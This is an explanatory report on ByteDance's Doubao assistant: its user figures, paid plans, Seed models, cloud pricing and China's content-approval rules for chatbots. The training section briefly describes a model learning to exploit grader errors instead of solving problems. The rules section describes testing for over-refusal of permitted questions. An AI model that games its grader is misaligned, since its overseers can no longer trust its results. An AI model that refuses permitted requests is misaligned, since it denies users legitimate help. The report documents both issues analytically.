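# Doubao: ByteDance's chatbot, its models and the chips they run on

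## What Doubao is and how it became China's most-used AI app

Doubao (豆包, "bean bun") is an AI assistant that the Beijing technology company ByteDance launched in China in August 2023. It works on phones, computers and the web. It answers questions, searches the internet, drafts text, makes images and video, and holds conversations by voice or live video call. It is China's most-used AI app, with about 419 million users in September 2026.

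Zhang Yiming and Liang Rubo started ByteDance in 2012 with a news aggregator called Toutiao, according to Fortune. The company became a giant through short video, first with Douyin, launched in China in 2016, and then with TikTok, Douyin's international sister app, a year later. Its AI work is mainly in two divisions. Seed does the research and builds the models, and Volcano Engine, the cloud company, sells access to them. ByteDance sells the models under the Doubao brand, which is also the name of the app that runs on them.

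Those models are mostly language models, programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and that write an answer by predicting repeatedly. They read and write in tokens, which can be words, parts of words or pieces of an image. Every token takes computing power, so a chatbot's costs rise with its audience more than a news site's do. An app's audience is measured in monthly active users, who open it at least once in a month, and daily active users, who open it on a given day. Someone who tries Doubao once in a month adds as much to the monthly figure as someone who talks to it every evening, so the daily figure is the better guide to habit.

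### From launch to 419 million users

ByteDance began testing Doubao internally in June 2023 and opened it to the public two months later, using a language model called Skylark. KrASIA's *Doubao hits 100 million DAUs as ByteDance extends its AI lead* notes that launching early gave Doubao a head start over Kimi, from the startup Moonshot AI, and Tencent's Yuanbao. But the search company Baidu had released Ernie Bot in March 2023 and led at first.

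By April 2024 Doubao had passed Ernie, at least on iPhones. Zhang (2024), in *TikTok-owner ByteDance takes the lead in the race*, cites data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower showing that Doubao had almost 9 million iOS downloads in the year to April, against Ernie's 8 million, and more than 4 million monthly users. The lead was narrow and covered only a minority of phones, because the data left out Android. That May, ByteDance counted 26 million monthly users across phones and computers. By November 2024, outside estimates had reached about 60 million, the most of any AI app in China.

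DeepSeek, a startup whose model did far better than most people had expected, overtook Doubao in early 2025 with its own chatbot. Doubao had regained the lead by the summer. It had 157 million monthly users in August 2025, up 6.6 per cent in a month, while DeepSeek had 143 million, down 4 per cent, according to Chow's *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China’s most popular AI app*. The data came from QuestMobile, a Chinese market research firm, which also found that almost 40 per cent of the people who left DeepSeek's chatbot in May had switched to Doubao. By December Doubao had more than 100 million users a day.

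Over the Lunar New Year holiday in February 2026, the big companies spent heavily to win users from one another. Tencent gave away 1 billion yuan (about $149 million) in cash through Yuanbao, and Alibaba put 3 billion yuan into free food, shopping and entertainment through its assistant, Qwen. ByteDance had an exclusive partnership with state television's holiday gala. Doubao's daily users peaked at 145 million, Qwen's at 73.5 million and Yuanbao's at 40.5 million, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI*. Many new users did not stay. One 19-year-old delivery driver ordered one free milk tea through Qwen and went back to Doubao, according to Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile*.

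Monthly figures for the spring and summer of 2026 are harder to read, because three firms count and their results differ widely.

| Month | Doubao's monthly users | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 157 million | QuestMobile |
| March 2026 | 345 million | QuestMobile |
| April 2026 | 336 million | Aicpb |
| May 2026 | 330 million | Aicpb |
| May or June 2026 | 382 million | QuestMobile |
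| June 2026 | 528 million | Xsignal (app and website) |
| September 2026 | 419 million | QuestMobile |

The 330 million in Yicai Global's *ByteDance’s AI App Doubao to Launch Paid Professional Version* is for May and comes from Aicpb.com, a site that ranks AI products. It was 1.8 per cent below April and the first fall in Doubao's monthly audience. The 382 million comes from QuestMobile's half-year report of 14 July and could be for May or June. TechNode, summarising that report, dated the 499 million total for all AI apps to May but added that Doubao gained 13.78 million users in June. Even if the 382 million is for June, QuestMobile's May figure would be about 368 million, 38 million above Aicpb's. For Qwen, Aicpb has the higher figure, with 234 million in May, as 第一财经's *豆包将推付费版，第三方称上月月活首次下滑* (2026) reported, against 167 million in QuestMobile's report. No simple correction converts one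 firm's series into the other's, so a trend is only worth reading within a single firm's figures.

Xsignal's figure is higher partly because it also counts people who use Doubao in a browser. Its series is the best evidence on the holiday spending. *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026) reports that Qwen rose from 72 million monthly users in January to 322 million in February, fell back below 190 million, and recovered to just over 200 million in June. Doubao stayed at around 500 million from March onwards.

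QuestMobile's series is the longest and the one most reporters use, but it has limits. It ranks "AI-native" apps, a category that excludes the assistants phone makers build into their handsets, as 三言财经's *机构：豆包上半年月活超3.8亿，跻身全网APP前16* (2026) points out. It also measures AI plug-ins inside other apps separately, so the total probably leaves out people who only message Doubao inside Douyin, where it appears much like another contact. The apps' audiences overlap too. Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek add up to 679 million users in a market of 499 million people, so many people must use more than one. For September, QuestMobile gave a "deduplicated" total, which counts each person once. Press accounts of the half-year ranking do not use that label, so some of the rise from 382 to 419 million could come from a difference in counting.

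Doubao's audience grew over the summer, but use per person fell. In September the average user opened the app 72.0 times and spent 132.5 minutes in it, down 6.1 and 7.8 per cent from June, according to 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile报告称AI应用入口大战接近尾声 豆包DeepSeek月人均使用超65次* (2026). DeepSeek's users opened their app 65.9 times, up 5.8 per cent, and spent 136.7 minutes, up 9.5 per cent. These changes imply that Doubao led by nearly 20 minutes a month in June, before trailing by four in September. Part of Doubao's decline may be due to new users, since people who join a popular app late tend to use it less and lower the average. The average user still opened Doubao more often than in the first quarter, when the figure was 54.8 times a month. Other assistants were well behind, with Yuanbao's users averaging 38.7 sessions in September and Qwen's fewer than 20, according to 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声*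 (2026), an AI-generated summary of the same report.

Doubao had about 140 million daily users in March 2026 and more than 200 million by September, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026) for the later figure. If the daily and monthly figures for September are both right, nearly half of Doubao's monthly users use it on any given day, which suggests that using it has become a habit.

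### Why Doubao leads

The obvious explanation is Douyin, which has more than a billion monthly users to whom ByteDance can promote Doubao whenever it likes. In *Doubao prepares paid subscriptions as ByteDance seeks AI returns*, Cheng credits Doubao's growth more to this traffic and the app's ease of use than to its model's intelligence, and sees the effect most clearly in China's smaller cities. This is a judgement, and Cheng gives no count of how many users arrived through Douyin, but it fits what happened to DeepSeek. With a celebrated model but no such channel, DeepSeek took first place within weeks but could not hold it.

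Paid advertising explains less of Doubao's growth. A ByteDance insider told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that Doubao had cost less to promote than any other ByteDance product that had passed 100 million daily users. But an insider has an incentive to say so, and promotion inside Douyin may not be recorded as marketing spending. Tencent's Yuanbao offers better evidence. Tencent had spent nearly 6 billion yuan advertising it by July 2025, according to an outside estimate in KrASIA, and the app briefly topped the download charts. A year later, Xsignal put it below 100 million monthly users. ByteDance reportedly cut its promotional spending on Doubao at the start of 2026 because of computing costs, yet QuestMobile's count of Doubao's users kept rising.

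Li Bangzhu, who founded Aicpb, told Chow that the Doubao team keeps asking which practical problems people need solved, rather than just adding model capabilities. Fortune (2026) draws a similar contrast with Alibaba, which gives many of its models away to developers, while ByteDance has largely kept its own closed and competed on design. One Doubao photo feature, which makes three-frame collages, brought in millions of downloads a day at its height. Doubao also added live video calls in May 2025, the month when so many of DeepSeek's departing users chose it. That timing is only suggestive, because nobody has separated the effect of voice and video from that of ByteDance's other changes that year.

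Free access also contributes to Doubao's popularity, but it can't explain why people choose Doubao over Qwen, DeepSeek or Yuanbao, which are free too. It makes it easy for users to switch to Doubao or away from it. Until the summer of 2026, nobody knew what would happen if ByteDance began to charge.

### How the app earns money

Doubao earns little for its size. In the first half of 2026 it took in less than 1 million yuan (about $147,000) a day, mostly from shopping commissions, according to a report by the business outlet LatePost cited in 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026). That is under half a Chinese cent for each of its more than 200 million daily users. LatePost put the daily cost of computing in the tens of millions of yuan. Xsignal separately estimated that running the models costs about 8 billion yuan a year, or 22 million a day. Neither estimate is audited, but costs would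 have to be overstated more than twentyfold for the app to break even.

The commissions come from Douyin's shops. Since October 2025, Doubao has been able to answer product questions with recommendations and links to buy. According to Cheng, ByteDance also tried direct advertising on a small scale but held back a wider release because the ads spoiled the experience. Cheng adds that users have warmed to the shopping suggestions since April 2026. ByteDance has also been testing in-app payment so that users can buy without leaving the conversation.

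At the start of May 2026, Doubao's App Store page listed three monthly subscriptions alongside the free basic version: a standard plan for 68 yuan, an enhanced plan for 200 and a professional plan for 500 (Caixin, *ByteDance Plans Subscriptions for AI Chatbot Doubao*, 2026). ByteDance promised in June that search, writing, image generation and voice and video chat would remain free, and it began selling the plans on 24 June. Free users keep unlimited basic chat and search but face caps on heavier work such as making videos or slides. According to 龙, in *豆包正式推出收费版，三档定价、最高一年6000元，贵不贵？*, the standard plan raises those caps at least fivefold and adds a stronger model, while the two more expensive plans allow four and ten times as much as the standard plan. The standard plan costs about half as much as ChatGPT Plus.

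Users disliked the idea of paying. The South China Morning Post interviewed 12 people in mainland China for *ByteDance's AI subscription gamble* (2026), and 10 were reluctant to pay, because of the price and because Doubao was not good enough at work tasks. The sample was small, but the complaint was widespread. A discussion of the plans on the social network Weibo drew 370 million views, and a student quoted in Sixth Tone's *Bot for Profit* said that Doubao had started to forget everything within ten minutes and that she would find another chatbot if it charged. The fall of about 6 million users in Aicpb's May figures looked like a first wave of departures. But QuestMobile counted 13.78 million more users in June, which suggests that if people left over the price, others soon replaced them.

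It is unclear whether enough Doubao users will pay. Baidu's Ernie Bot had earned less than $500,000 from subscriptions and in-app purchases by May 2024, and Baidu made it free in April 2025. Kimi already sold paid plans when Doubao's went live, but Qwen, DeepSeek and Yuanbao were still free, according to Channels TV's *ByteDance Rolls Out Paid Subscriptions For China’s Largest AI Chatbot*. Morgan Stanley analysts expected between 0.3 and 3 per cent of Chinese chatbot users to subscribe, which would bring Doubao $101 million to $1.5 billion a year. 36Kr reported that ByteDance will not judge Doubao in 2026 by its share of paying users.

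### Office work, phones and a personal agent

ByteDance has been shifting effort from conversation towards tasks that people or their employers will pay for. LatePost reported in September 2026 that ByteDance was halving a team of about 50 that handled strategy and evaluation for the chat product. Doubao's head of public relations, Liu Xing, denied this and said that the reorganisation had affected 11 people and that three had left, according to TechNode's *Doubao says reports of mass layoffs in its general-session team are inaccurate* (2026). Both accounts describe a shift towards teams that work on shopping and office products.

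The main office product is Doubao Work, which ByteDance released on 25 August 2026. It is an agent, meaning software that takes a goal, splits it into steps and carries them out. It is closely integrated with ByteDance's workplace platform, Lark, and with permission it can operate other programs on the user's computer. By 18 November ByteDance claimed more than 8 million daily users and over 2 billion yuan (about $300 million) in annual recurring revenue from businesses. That figure is a yearly rate, not money already received, but it comes to about 5.5 million yuan a day, several times what the whole consumer app was earning in the spring.

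Tencent is ahead of ByteDance in AI office apps. Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge* cites Tencent's own figures, which give its WorkBuddy more than 10 million daily users in early November and annualized sales of over $500 million. Alibaba competes with Qwen Office, which draws on its workplace platform DingTalk, but the published comparison has no user count for it, so it is unclear whether Doubao Work is ahead of it. 李 (2026) reported in *豆包工作上线三个月DAU破800万，企业ARR突破20亿元* that since November Doubao Work customers have been able to choose models from Kimi, DeepSeek and the startup Zhipu as well as ByteDance's own, which is one sign of how hard ByteDance is trying to compete.

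The phone assistant has run into more trouble. In December 2025, ByteDance previewed a version of Doubao that works across the whole phone and can use other apps on the owner's behalf. Companies behind some of those apps resisted, understandably, since such an assistant stands between an app and its customers. A second-generation Doubao phone for consumers went on sale in September 2026, but the trouble continued. Within days, the assistant's operators were advising owners of one handset, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, to stop repeatedly trying to log in to Tencent's game *Honor of Kings* after reports that it was forcing them offline, according to headlines listed with 吕 (2026), in *豆包工作日活突破800万，企业客户ARR突破20亿元*.

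On 24 November 2026 the Doubao team opened an invitation-only test of Xiaodou, a separate personal assistant that can complete tasks on its own initiative. TechNode's *ByteDance opens invitation-only beta for Xiaodou personal AI assistant* (2026) describes Xiaodou as a testing ground whose features will gradually move into Doubao. ByteDance gave no timetable for the move.

### Cici, now Dola

Outside China, ByteDance offers a different assistant, Dola, which it launched as Cici, also in August 2023, and later renamed. QuestMobile's figures for Doubao cover the Chinese market, so they don't include Dola's users. Zeyi Yang reported in Wired in October 2025 that the app was gaining popularity around the world with little publicity.

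At that point Cici ran on OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, even as ByteDance was selling its own Doubao models to businesses in China. Its popularity up to then is therefore evidence of ByteDance's skill at building and distributing an app, but not of the quality of Seed's models. ByteDance began moving Dola to Seed models in February 2026 and finished in April.

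## The models and the cloud service that sells them

ByteDance launched Doubao in 2023 on a language model called Skylark, the predecessor of the Seed models that now run both Doubao and Dola. In May 2024 it released a new set of models under the Doubao name, at prices low enough to start a price war among Chinese AI companies. In 2025 it released Doubao 1.5 Pro, followed by the reasoning model Seed1.5-Thinking, Seed1.6 and Seed1.8. Seed2.0 came out in February 2026 in three sizes (Pro, Lite and Mini), and Seed2.1 came out on 23 June in two (Pro and Turbo).

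ByteDance was still preparing a larger next generation of models in early December 2026. Volcano Engine offers Doubao-Seed-Evolving, a version for coding and agents that it planned to update two to four times a month, according to 财经网's *豆包大模型2.1发布，Seedance 2.5将于7月上线* (2026). Customers who choose it may therefore be using a better model than the one Seed tested in June.

### How Seed trains a model to reason

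The technical report *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) describes one of these models, a mixture of experts with 200 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Many of its layers consist of separate blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The model uses only 20 billion parameters for any one token, so it needs roughly as much computing as a model a tenth of its size, although the chips' memory still has to hold all 200 billion. Because Doubao has so many users, this saves ByteDance a lot of computing.

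A model trained only to predict text is not good at working through hard problems, so Seed added two stages of training. In the first, the model learned to imitate 400,000 examples, three quarters of them problems with checkable answers. Human experts, working with an internal model, produced the first few dozen long solutions. Seed trained an early reasoning model on those, used it to generate many more, and kept the ones that reached the right answer.

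Seed then trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem several times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely. The problems included about 100,000 in mathematics and science, programming tasks with tests, and about 10,000 logic puzzles whose difficulty Seed could adjust as the model improved. Creative writing has no correct answer to check, so Seed used another model, trained on human preferences, to compare pairs of responses.

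Grading is difficult even in mathematics, because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as 2¹⁹ and 524,288. If the grader makes mistakes, the model can learn to exploit them instead of solving the problem. Seed's first grader judged 82.7 per cent of 456 difficult cases correctly. A second grader, which reasoned step by step before deciding, reached 99.3 per cent. Seed had picked those cases because the first grader was unreliable on them, so the difference on ordinary problems was much smaller.

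For each token, the training tries to increase this quantity:

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) × A )

Here r is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that made the attempt, and A measures how much better the attempt went than expected. The clip function holds r between two limits, which removes the benefit of changing the model too much in a single update. If the upper limit is 1.2, an update has no reason to raise a token's probability from 1 per cent to more than 1.2 per cent, so a good but unusual step becomes more likely only slowly. Seed raised the upper limit and left the lower one unchanged. It also discarded problems that the model always solved or always failed, because the model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts score the same.

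In results that are now dated, Seed1.5-Thinking scored 86.7 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 79.8 for DeepSeek's R1. But it scored only 12.9 per cent on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, while R1 scored 30.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.9. Seed said this was because recall depends more on a model's size than on its reasoning.

ByteDance keeps its main models closed but has released some of its work. Anyone can download Seed-OSS-36B, which has 36 billion parameters and can take in up to 512,000 tokens at once, according to NVIDIA's *Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct*. ByteDance also open-sourced its training framework, veRL, in 2024. veRL has probably had more influence than Seed-OSS-36B, because many other developers now use it for reinforcement learning. ByteDance's Seed team also published a design called Hyper-Connections, which widens the path that carries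 information between a model's layers. DeepSeek developed the idea further and used it in its V4 model.

### Seed2.1 against its American rivals

ByteDance Seed acknowledges in its *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) that the model has "considerable gaps" with Anthropic's Claude in coding and a fairly obvious gap with Gemini in long-tail knowledge, meaning specialised facts that each come up rarely. The scores that Seed compiled itself for the successor model, in *Seed2.1*, suggest that both gaps remained in June 2026.

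| Benchmark | Subject | Seed2.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA | Specialist knowledge | 70.8 | 68.5 | 72.7 | 76.6 |
| BeyondAIME | Competition mathematics | 87.0 | 79.0 | 91.0 | 90.0 |
| Workspace Bench | Office documents | 53.0 | 55.1 | 58.7 | 32.8 |
| Agent Startup Bench | Work for AI startups | 68.8 | 62.3 | 68.1 | 45.7 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | Writing a whole code project | 47.0 | 58.2 | 45.1 | 33.4 |
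| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Command-line tasks | 71.0 | 71.7 | 73.8 | 70.7 |
| SWE-Atlas | Debugging | 35.2 | 38.7 | 44.7 | 23.6 |
| CharXiv-RQ | Reading charts | 85.4 | 82.1 | 83.2 | 83.5 |
| BabyVision | Basic visual perception | 73.7 | 22.2 | 55.9 | 54.4 |
| ERQA | Spatial reasoning | 72.0 | 52.5 | 64.5 | 70.8 |

Seed's full list has ten tests of knowledge, reasoning, office work and coding. Seed2.1 Pro comes first in only one, Agent Startup Bench, and by less than a point. GPT-5.5 beats it in eight, and Claude Opus 4.7 beats it in six. But Seed2.1 Pro leads in all seven image tests for which Seed gives scores for all four models. It also did well in video tests, though Seed compared it only with Gemini models in those.

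Seed chose the tests, which is a reason for caution, but not all the results favor its model. GPT-5.5 and Gemini both beat Seed2.1 Pro on BeyondAIME, a test Seed created. In Seed2.0's agent tests, Seed gave each rival the higher of its published score and the score Seed obtained, which makes it harder to understate a competitor's performance.

The launch publicity was less balanced. Volcano Engine announced that Seed2.1 Pro had beaten GPT-5.5 on NL2Repo-Bench (张, *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线，Seedance 2.5预计7月初正式上线*). It had, but Claude Opus 4.7 scored 11 points higher still. In another comparison, more than 60 per cent of developers preferred Seed2.1 Pro's code to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had already replaced. Volcano Engine also cited the top score on GDPval, OpenAI's test of real tasks from 44 occupations, and a win over Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on SciCode, a test of scientific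 programming.

Code Arena is an outside evaluation in which people compare web pages built by different models. A preview of Seed2.1 ranked eighth there, according to ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.1 Officially Released* (2026). This is a good result but well short of the lead. Newer rivals, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have appeared since June, so Seed2.1's relative position has probably worsened.

On 3 December 2026, Zhu Wenjia, a Seed manager responsible for post-training, said in a speech that ByteDance was not at the front of this wave of AI and that the gap to "frontier labs" such as OpenAI and Anthropic remained fairly large. The text of the speech appears in 王 (2026), *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！*. Companies rarely gain by saying they are behind, so Zhu's statement is better evidence of how ByteDance's models compare than a launch-day comparison.

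Zhu's explanation was partly that the leading labs had already bet on having models reason for longer before answering by the second half of 2024, and that their progress in coding was then faster than ByteDance expected. Zhu also pointed to resources, citing industry guesses that those labs train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, several times what Chinese companies use, and that models generate at least half of this text. Producing 100 trillion usable tokens that way might mean generating 1,000 trillion and discarding most of them.

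### Why Seed refuses to distil

Zhu acknowledged that distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, would be the quickest way to catch up. But ByteDance's leadership ruled it out at an internal Seed meeting in July 2026, according to *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026).

Zhu gave two reasons. The first is that distillation has a limited future. The most useful thing to copy is a strong model's reasoning, and Zhu expects that to become harder to read as models do more of their thinking in internal numerical states instead of words. The second, which Zhu considered more important, is that distillation keeps a team from learning how to make a better model itself. Adding a few trillion tokens of another model's best work late in training makes the scores jump, but nobody can then tell whether the earlier training was any good, which is what the team most needs to know.

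The second argument is more convincing, though it depends on what ByteDance wants. A company content to stay a few months behind could distil indefinitely and save a lot of money. Refusing to distil only makes sense for a company that hopes to lead, and Zhu admitted that ByteDance isn't certain it can. If it falls behind, Zhu said, it could end up in a very weak position or suffer serious consequences. This may already be happening. Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's co-founder, accepted in August that refusing had left its models behind those of its peers, according to a summary in DoNews' *字节Seed*.

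Outsiders cannot verify ByteDance's claim that it doesn't distil other companies' models. The account of Seed1.5-Thinking's training is consistent with the claim, since it describes the model imitating solutions from human experts and Seed's own models.

Zhu said that the next Seed model will start from a much larger base, because small models can handle everyday tasks well but reach a limit on rare and difficult ones. Results from existing Seed models fit this view. Seed1.5-Thinking was weak at factual recall, Seed2.0 trailed Gemini in long-tail knowledge, and Seed2.1 Pro was still almost six points behind Gemini on SuperGPQA. To concentrate its resources, ByteDance has declined to invest in any other company that makes general-purpose models.

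Zhu gave no size. In August, ByteDance was reportedly discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters, 25 times as many as Seed1.5-Thinking, but the plan was at an early stage and the company had not announced it, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026). In November, 钛媒体's commentary *曾妍的新论文，就是字节“10万亿”路线图* interpreted a new ByteDance paper as a route to 10 trillion, but the 5 trillion figure has better support. Zhu said that a larger model is worth training only with much more high-quality data, which ByteDance is buying and also producing itself.

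### What Volcano Engine sells and what it charges

Businesses and developers use the Doubao models through Ark, Volcano Engine's model platform. Their software sends requests to a model, and Volcano Engine bills them for the tokens in each request and reply. The cloud industry calls this "model as a service". Output costs more than input because a model can process many input tokens at once but must generate output one token at a time. Cached input is cheapest because the model has recently processed the same text, such as the earlier part of a long task, and the servers can reuse the saved computations.

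In May 2024 the main Doubao model cost 0.8 yuan per million input tokens. Seed2.1 Pro costs 6 yuan for input, 1.2 for cached input and 30 for output. Its input price is seven and a half times the 2024 price, and even its cached input costs more than fresh input did then, though the two models are hardly comparable. The flagship's price has also risen since Seed2.0 Pro, for which ByteDance Seed listed representative prices of 3.41 yuan for input and 17.04 for output. Seed2.1 Pro's prices, a little over four months later, were about three quarters higher. Turbo costs half as much as Seed2.1 Pro, slightly less than Seed2.0 Pro did. There are still cheaper models, such as Seed2.0 Lite, which cost about 0.64 yuan for input, and Mini, which cost 0.22.

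Volcano Engine puts the combined cost of Seed2.1 Pro in coding and agent work at 1.96 yuan per million tokens. Zhang gives no breakdown, but the figure would result if 1 per cent of the tokens were output and 90 per cent of the input were cached. Input would then average 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.68 yuan per million tokens, and the average across all tokens would be 0.99 × 1.68 + 0.01 × 30 = 1.96 yuan.

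Those proportions are plausible for an agent that rereads a large code project at every step and changes a few lines, but they would be wrong for most other uses. The average price is 3.10 yuan if output rises to 5 per cent, and 6.24 yuan if output stays at 1 per cent but nothing is cached. A customer who wants long answers to short questions will pay much more than 1.96 yuan.

The company also says that Seed2.1 Pro costs nearly 80 per cent less to use than Claude Opus 4.6. List prices suggest a saving of roughly that size. At 6.8 yuan to the dollar, Seed2.1 Pro costs about $0.88 for input and $4.41 for output, against the $5 and $25 that ByteDance Seed listed for Claude Opus 4.5. The saving on a finished job also depends on how many tokens each model needs and how often it has to try again.

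Volcano Engine has more than 1.1 million business and individual customers, according to 纪 (2026), in *豆包2.1杀到生产现场*. The company says that Doubao models are in more than 7 million cars and that nine of the world's ten largest phone makers are customers. But in ByteDance Seed's breakdown from early 2026, internet companies accounted for the vast majority of traffic in mainland China. Manufacturing, cars and communications each accounted for less than 1 per cent, which suggests that drivers don't use the models in their cars much. ByteDance Seed suggested that its earlier models may not have been good enough for traditional industries. Among customers who agreed to share their data, the most common task was extracting information from unorganised text, and coding had only a small share.

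Volcano Engine also sells Seedance, Seed's family of video models, which generate picture and sound together. Seedance 2.5, released on 31 July 2026, makes clips of up to 30 seconds and accepts up to 30 images, 10 videos and 10 audio clips as references, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). A faster version, Seedance 2.5 flash, followed in November at about 0.99 yuan per second of 720p video, 34 per cent less than the full model, according to 杨's *字节火山引擎发布 Seedance 2.5 flash 视频模型* (2026). The full model therefore costs about 1.5 yuan per second, the same price as 50,000 tokens of output from Seed2.1 Pro. Tan Dai, Volcano Engine's president, said that people used its video models mostly at weekends until Seedance 2.0, when weekday use overtook weekend use, a sign that customers were using them for work. Seedance 3.0 may arrive in late December 2026,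 according to a filmmaker's social media post cited in TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026), but ByteDance has not confirmed the date.

### 180 trillion tokens a day

Use of the Doubao models grew about 1,500-fold, from 120 billion tokens a day in May 2024 to more than 180 trillion in June 2026, according to company figures reported by 李 (2026) in *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍*. The rate of growth has fallen, although Tan said growth showed no sign of slowing, which is true only of the number of tokens added. Use rose more than tenfold in the year to June 2026, which implies a rise of somewhat less than 150-fold the year before. Daily use had passed 120 trillion tokens by 2 April 2026, and its growth from then to late June was equivalent to about sixfold a year.

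Tokens are also an imperfect measure of useful work. Agents and video generation have driven much of the recent growth, and both use large numbers of tokens. In the token mix used to calculate the 1.96 yuan price, about 89 of every 100 tokens in an agent's task are text that the model has already read. A company that moves from chat to agents can therefore use many times more tokens without a matching increase in the number of tasks it completes.

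Most of these tokens may not be sales either. Customers used 1,944 trillion tokens on China's public clouds in 2025, and Volcano Engine supplied 49.5 per cent of them, more than any other provider, according to 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). That is about 962 trillion for the year, or 2.6 trillion a day. If ByteDance's total use grew slightly more than tenfold to reach 180 trillion tokens a day, it was a little under 18 trillion a day in mid-2025, and Volcano Engine's public-cloud tokens were only about 15 per cent of that. The share for the whole year was probably even smaller, because use was climbing steeply and the daily average was probably above the mid-year level.

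The gap probably exists because the market figure counts what outside customers buy, while ByteDance's total includes use by Doubao, Douyin and its other products. 证券时报 gives neither a source nor a definition for the market figure, so some of the difference could come from other things the figure leaves out, such as video or use outside China, but only a very large omission could explain the whole gap. ByteDance was probably by far the biggest user of its own models in 2025. If the proportions were the same in June 2026, outside customers would account for about 26 trillion of the 180 trillion tokens a day, and ByteDance would be paying for the computing behind most of the rest itself.

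## How Chinese content rules shape what Doubao says

A company must register a chatbot like Doubao with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, before opening it to the public in mainland China. The main rules are China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public, but not to models that a company uses only internally.

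Article 4 requires these services to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official ideals for the country and its citizens. It bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. It also bans terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". Other provisions deal with privacy, copyright and discrimination. Companies must also label generated images and video, both of which Doubao makes.

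### How a chatbot gets clearance

Under Article 17, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and then file its algorithm with the CAC. The filing is laborious and mainly tests whether a model is likely to violate core socialist values, according to China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the process as government approval before release.

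ByteDance received approval for Skylark and Doubao at the end of August 2023. Baidu also received approval that month, according to *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026). By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

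Clearance meant that ByteDance had completed the required steps and could offer Doubao to everyone. It did not certify the truth of Doubao's answers or any models ByteDance had yet to build, so the CAC keeps checking services after launch. According to Pan and Xu, the CAC reported during a campaign from April to July 2025 that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their filters.

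The company is also legally responsible for what its chatbot produces, as if it were the publisher. If it finds illegal content, it must stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model and report it to the authorities. If it finds a user doing something illegal with the service, it must act against the user, keep the records and report that too.

### The questions a model must refuse and the ones it must answer

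Doubao got its clearance six months before TC260, a national standards committee, published a final technical document on the assessment, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says the document sets a clear standard for the assessment under Article 17. Its successor, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, has been in force since 1 November 2025.

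The 2025 standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight risks concern core socialist values, nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern the rights of other people. The remaining two risks, inaccurate content and unreliable content, apply to sensitive uses such as medical information.

An assessment needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords covering the first two groups, updated at least once a week. It also needs three banks of test questions, updated monthly.

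| What the test measures | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Refusals of questions the model must refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% |
| Refusals of questions the model must not refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% |

The last bank has to include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, so a company can't pass by having its model avoid China altogether. Suppose one model gives 930 acceptable answers out of 1,000 (93 per cent), refuses 288 of the 300 questions it must refuse (96 per cent), and refuses 12 of the 300 it must not (4 per cent). That model passes. A more cautious model gives 980 acceptable answers and refuses 297 of the forbidden questions, but it fails because it also refuses 24 of the permitted ones (8 per cent).

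In the over-refusal test, a reply that follows the official line counts as an answer, so companies have a reason to train their models to use approved wording on sensitive subjects. Users may find such wording harder to notice than a refusal.

The 90 per cent pass mark applies to the model's raw output, so a company can't reach it by adding a filter afterwards and has to rely mainly on training. A model that passes may still produce a listed risk in up to one raw answer in ten, and the company is responsible for what reaches the public. Filters catch some of these answers, and the standard separately requires companies to screen what users type.

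### Where control enters an answer

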